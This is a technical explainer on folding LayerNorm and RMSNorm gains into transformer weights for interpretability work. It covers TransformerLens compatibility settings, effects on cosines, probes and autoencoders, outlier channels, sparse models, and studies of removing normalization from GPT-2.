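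In 64-bit arithmetic, the fold was exact to about $10^{-16}$. For the whole model at 32 bits, the output scores differed by up to 0.00056, which could be accumulated rounding error or a small mistake. TransformerLens' developers tell the two apart by switching to 64-bit arithmetic, which shrinks rounding error by roughly eight orders of magnitude but leaves the difference caused by a bug the same size. That factor is about what one would expect, since a 64-bit number has 29 more bits of precision than a 32-bit one, and $2^{29}$ is about 540 million.

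Saving the folded weights in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can change each weight by up to 0.4 percent, so it is better to keep the folded copy at 32 bits.

Mixture-of-experts models need more care, because a tiny error can make the router select a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that Mixtral's scores at half precision differed from the reference model's with a standard deviation of about 0.002. Comparing the selected experts as well as the scores shows whether a discrepancy started with the router.

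The rotation in the last step tests whether the analyst has folded every gain. Comparing outputs before the rotation tests only whether the folds already made are correct, because a gain left in place doesn't change the outputs. After the rotation, an overlooked gain multiplies mixtures of the original coordinates, so the outputs no longer match.

In a LayerNorm model, the analyst also has to replace each LayerNorm with RMSNorm before the rotation. Once the analyst has centered the stream, its coordinates average zero at every token, and LayerNorm's own centering does nothing. The rotated coordinates no longer average zero, so LayerNorm's centering would delete part of the signal.

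A model with post-norm or output gains should fail the rotation check. If such a model uses RMSNorm, the analyst can instead reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, adjusting the weights and gains to match. If the outputs change, the analyst has missed a path.

### What TransformerLens does to the weights

Most interpretability researchers leave this work to software. TransformerLens applies four changes in its compatibility mode. The setting names in the table come from TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*.

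| Setting | Change to the weights | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | Moves normalization gains and biases into the matrices that follow | Activations after the normalization change |
| `center_writing_weights` | Removes the mean from everything written to the stream | The stream averages zero |
| `center_unembed` | Subtracts the average token's unembedding vector from every token's | All scores for a prompt shift by the same amount |
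| `fold_value_biases` | Moves value biases into attention's output bias | Values and head outputs lose a constant |

With LayerNorm, `fold_ln` can also center the matrices that read the stream by subtracting each row's mean. This does not change $w^\top n$ for a row $w$, because the entries of $n$, the vector after LayerNorm's division, average zero. RMSNorm does not center its output, so TransformerLens' developers specify that this centering must be off for RMSNorm models. Centering the weights that write to the stream would also change an RMSNorm model's function.

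Moving the value biases combines a constant from every head into one vector. Each head's output is easier to read without its constant, since it doesn't matter which head a constant came from. An analyst should turn this setting off for GPT-OSS because its attention weights do not sum to one.

A fifth setting, off by default, uses a singular value decomposition to pick a new basis inside each head. It turns the output matrix into a rotation, so a head's internal vector has the same length as its contribution to the stream. The new basis for queries and keys is not valid under rotary position encoding, which allows only rotations and scalings within pairs of coordinates.

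TransformerLens changed its defaults in version 3. The older loader, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, folded and centered weights automatically. According to the migration guide, its replacement, `TransformerBridge`, keeps the raw weights until the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The same analysis code can therefore read folded weights under one version and unfolded weights under the other. Because `enable_compatibility_mode()` overwrites the weights, the only way to recover the originals is to reload the model.

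Researchers very commonly measure which tokens a direction in the stream promotes by taking its dot product with each token's unembedding vector. Folding in the final gain changes these vectors. If a token's stored vector is $(1, 1)$ and the final gain is $(2, 0.5)$, the model uses $(2, 0.5)$. According to a comment in the TransformerLens code, the stored vectors are misleading without the fold.

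Folding changes a model's scores only by rounding error, although TransformerLens' developers advise against using compatibility mode to compare scores with Hugging Face's on the grounds that folding changes the weights. The `center_unembed` setting does shift the scores, so for an output check one can turn it off or compare log-probabilities. Centering would also change the log-probabilities of models that pass their final scores through a tanh to limit their size, because a constant added before a tanh does not cancel in the softmax. The code detects these models and skips the centering.

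For OLMo 2, whose normalizations come after attention and the feed-forward unit, the software marks folding as unsupported. RecreationalMath's *Add Olmo2 architecture adapter tests* proposed a test to ensure that folding stays unsupported, because the ordinary fold would corrupt the weights. The labels can also mislead, since `ln1` in TransformerLens means the normalization before attention in a Llama model but the one after attention in OLMo 2. In post-norm models, some recording points that normally capture the stream before a normalization capture a different vector instead.

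Software sometimes skips a fold that is mathematically possible. The gains in mixture-of-experts models can be folded as long as the router and all the experts absorb them, but the older loader, in the code listed under TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, skips these models with a warning that their gains "can't be folded".

### What folding changes

Let $n$ be the vector after the division, and let $g$ and $b$ be the layer's gain and bias. The table covers folding $g$ and $b$ forward into the reading matrices.

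| Quantity | After the fold |
|---|---|
| Model outputs and attention weights | Unchanged |
| Queries, keys, values and feed-forward activations | Unchanged |
| Residual stream | Unchanged, unless the analyst also centers it |
| Vector recorded after the normalization | $n$ instead of $\mathrm{diag}(g)\,n + b$ |
| Column $j$ of a reading matrix | Multiplied by $g_j$ |
| Lengths of rows, and cosines between them | Different in general |
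| Gradient for the residual stream | Unchanged |
| Gradient for column $j$ of a reading matrix | Divided by $g_j$ |

Folding a gain into a weight matrix can change the cosines between its rows a lot. The rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have a cosine of 0, but a gain of $(2, 0.5)$ turns them into $(2, 0.5)$ and $(2, -0.5)$, which have a cosine of 0.88. Two hidden units that look unrelated in the stored weights may therefore respond to nearly the same inputs.

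The folded cosine is better to report because, without folding, doubling a gain and halving the matching column changes the cosine but not the function the model computes. After folding, the only changes to a pre-norm RMSNorm model's residual stream that preserve the function are a rotation and an overall scaling, and neither affects the angle between two rows. The nonlinearity fixes the axes of a feed-forward layer's hidden units, so their folded cosines depend only on the function, except for the sign in the up matrix.

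Fine-tuning the folded model may give different results from fine-tuning the original, even though both start from the same function. The gradient steps differ, and weight decay penalizes different numbers, since a column that the original stored with length 1 and a gain of 4 has length 4 after folding.

Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A linear probe that computes $w^\top y + c$ from the unfolded vector $y = \mathrm{diag}(g)\,n + b$ will generally fail if it receives $n$ instead. The correction is exact:

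$$w^\top y + c = (\mathrm{diag}(g)\,w)^\top n + (c + w^\top b).$$

To convert a sparse autoencoder, the analyst folds the gain into the encoder in the same way. The decoder reconstructs $y$, so the analyst must also subtract $b$ from the reconstruction and then divide each coordinate by its gain, which must be nonzero.

Training a new autoencoder on folded activations is not equivalent to converting an old one. An autoencoder learns by reducing its squared reconstruction error, and for an estimate $\hat n$ of $n$, the error on unfolded activations is

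$$\lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2 = \sum_j g_j^2\,(n_j - \hat n_j)^2.$$

With gains of 2 and 0.5, an error in the first coordinate adds 16 times as much to the autoencoder's squared-error loss as the same error in the second. After folding, both errors add the same amount, so the autoencoder may learn different features. Autoencoders trained on the stream before normalization avoid this problem, although centering still affects them.

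### Outlier channels in LLaMA-13B

Statistics on single coordinates also depend on where a model stores its gains. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) looked for the operation that first produces outlier channels, which are coordinates that are large for nearly every token. They counted a coordinate as an outlier channel if its mean was more than four standard deviations above the overall average and its values varied little.

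In the first layer of LLaMA-13B, the normalization before attention sharply increased the number of outlier channels. Raman and colleagues examined its two steps separately and found that multiplying by the gain added outlier channels and the division added none.

An analyst who folds the gain and records the same layer will therefore see only the outlier channels present after the division. The model's outputs are the same, but the unevenness from the gain is now in the weights, where the columns for coordinates with large gains have grown. A statement such as "this layer has 30 outlier channels" is incomplete unless the analyst says whether the count includes the gain.

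The model still depends on the gains. Raman and colleagues took LLaMA-3.2-3B, which had a perplexity of 7.83, and replaced its unusually large or small gains with the average gain, leaving the other weights unchanged.

| Gains replaced | Perplexity | Same number of random gains replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond 6 standard deviations | 8.35 | 7.83 |
| Beyond 4 standard deviations | 11.42 | 7.91 |
| Beyond 2 standard deviations | 61.95 | 8.04 |

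One suggestion is to fine-tune the gains so that they vary less. Folding the gains into the next weight matrices also removes the activation outliers they create, without raising perplexity, because the matrices then apply the same scaling. In a low-precision model, folding helps only if the enlarged weight columns can be rounded with less error than the original activations.

Raman and colleagues found other outlier channels that first appear in the queries. Folding does not change these channels, because the folded query matrix produces exactly the same queries.

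### Sparse weights

In a sparse weight matrix, most entries are zero, and the positions of the nonzero entries show which units connect to which. Folding a nonzero gain preserves this pattern, because entry $W_{ij}$ becomes $W_{ij}g_j$, which is zero exactly when $W_{ij}$ is. Rotating the stream destroys the pattern. For example, the earlier matrix $Q$ turns the row $(2, 0)$ into $(1.2, 1.6)$. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates, a random rotation turns a row with one nonzero entry into a row with 4,096 of them.

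Centering also makes zero entries nonzero. For example, it turns the column $(0, 0, 3)$ into $(-1, -1, 2)$. For a sparse model, an analyst should fold the gains, skip the centering, and run the rotation check on a copy.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all weights are zero so that a person can trace the few connections a behaviour depends on. These models use RMSNorm, whose gains fold into the neighbouring matrices without changing the number of nonzero weights. RMSNorm also keeps a zero coordinate at zero, while LayerNorm would shift it by the mean.

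The gains in these models are foldable, but the requirement that most weights be zero still distinguishes the original axes of the stream from rotated ones. A rotated copy of the model computes the same function but is no longer sparse.

The size of a connection still depends on the gain. A weight of 0.1 with a gain of 5 has more effect than a weight of 0.4 with a gain of 1, so anyone who removes the smallest weights from a model should fold in the gains before ranking the weights.

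### Freezing or cancelling the division

Folding cannot remove the division by the vector's length, so each part of the stream still affects the scale of every other part. Analysts usually work around this by freezing the divisor at its value on a given input and treating the layer as linear.

Suppose two sublayers write $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ to the stream, and a token's unembedding vector is $(1, 0)$. The sum $(3, 4)$ has a root mean square of 3.54, so the token's score is 0.85. With a frozen divisor, the first sublayer contributes 0.85 and the second contributes nothing. But removing the second sublayer's output leaves $(3, 0)$, whose root mean square is 2.12, and the score rises to 1.41 because that output had increased the divisor.

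Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They compared direct logit attribution, which uses the frozen divisor, with the change in the correct token's score when they removed a head's output from the final stream. The average difference was 49 percent of the average size of the true effect. But frozen contributions add up to the actual score, which the effects of removing heads one at a time generally do not.

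In some models, an analyst can drop a division without changing the function. Gemma 4 normalizes its queries, keys and values separately in each head, which makes the division before attention redundant apart from the small constant $\epsilon$. If the stream $x$ has root mean square $r$, the query matrix computes $W_Q(x/r) = (W_Qx)/r$, and the next normalization removes the factor $1/r$. The same holds for keys and values. In open-machine's measurements on this model family, removing the division changed the scores by at most 0.00068, barely more than folding alone did, and perplexity by 0.0006 percent. The division before the feed-forward unit must stay, because the unit's nonlinearity responds differently when its input is rescaled.

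### Training a model to do without normalization

Elsewhere, removing the division changes the model, which then needs further training to recover. Baroni and colleagues replaced each LayerNorm in GPT-2 with a copy that divides by a fixed number, the average standard deviation over many tokens. Replacing all the layers at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned after each replacement, for 300 to 800 steps in total. They also added a penalty during training to make the standard deviation of the final stream more uniform across tokens. With every divisor fixed, the layers are affine and can be folded away completely.

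Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, remove the layers together, but gradually. Their RMSNorm version computes

$$t\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) + (1-t)\,c\,\mathrm{diag}(\tilde g)\,x,$$

where $c$ is a constant matched to the typical divisor and $\tilde g$ is a learned gain. The number $t$, which they call a gate, depends on the training step and not on the input. It starts at 1 and falls to 0, which leaves a constant gain that folds into the next matrix.

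The table gives the loss on held-out web text after fine-tuning.

| GPT-2 | LayerNorm kept | Removed one by one | Removed gradually, except the last | All removed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Removing LayerNorm seems to cause a small but real increase in loss. Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. The size of the increase also depends on the recipe. In the earlier work *You can remove GPT2’s LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, removal raised the loss of GPT-2 Small by 0.025, less than half the increase in the table.

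Average loss can hide rare failures. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the XL model without LayerNorm had a median loss of 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original, but its average loss was 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a handful of sequences. The gradually converted XL models did not fail this way and had average losses of 2.53 and 2.65.

Kanavalau and colleagues also trained small models of 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. Removing all but the last normalization raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 percent. In the largest model, the removal made text generation 10 to 14 percent faster, and folding the remaining gains increased the speedup to 15 to 18 percent.

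Kanavalau and colleagues explain why the last normalization is harder to remove. Once a model ranks the correct token first, it can lower its loss just by scaling up all its scores, which raises that token's probability. With the last normalization in place, the model can't do this by lengthening the residual stream, because the normalization divides the length out. Without this normalization, the scores grew rapidly during training until the researchers added a penalty that held the stream near a fixed size.

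Removing LayerNorm had mixed benefits for interpretability. In the GPT-2 models without it, the error of direct logit attribution fell from 49 percent to 0. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt, did not improve. Baroni and colleagues conclude that its errors probably come from other nonlinearities, not from LayerNorm as many researchers had thought.

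Removing LayerNorm also removed some of the original model's behaviour. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last feed-forward layer, which adjust the certainty of its predictions through the final LayerNorm. Replacing their activations with an average raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the converted model's. The converted model was more confident overall, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. First tokens' vectors, which had been several times longer than the others, shrank to an ordinary length. An analyst studying confidence or attention sinks in GPT-2 could therefore draw wrong conclusions from the converted model.

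Removing every division also means that any invertible change of basis in the stream leaves the function unchanged. Such a change can alter lengths and angles, so the cosine between two directions in the stream depends on which of the equivalent sets of weights is used. In the normalized model, this cosine is fixed once the gains are folded. Keeping the last normalization is enough to keep it fixed, because the only changes of basis still allowed are rotations and an overall scale.
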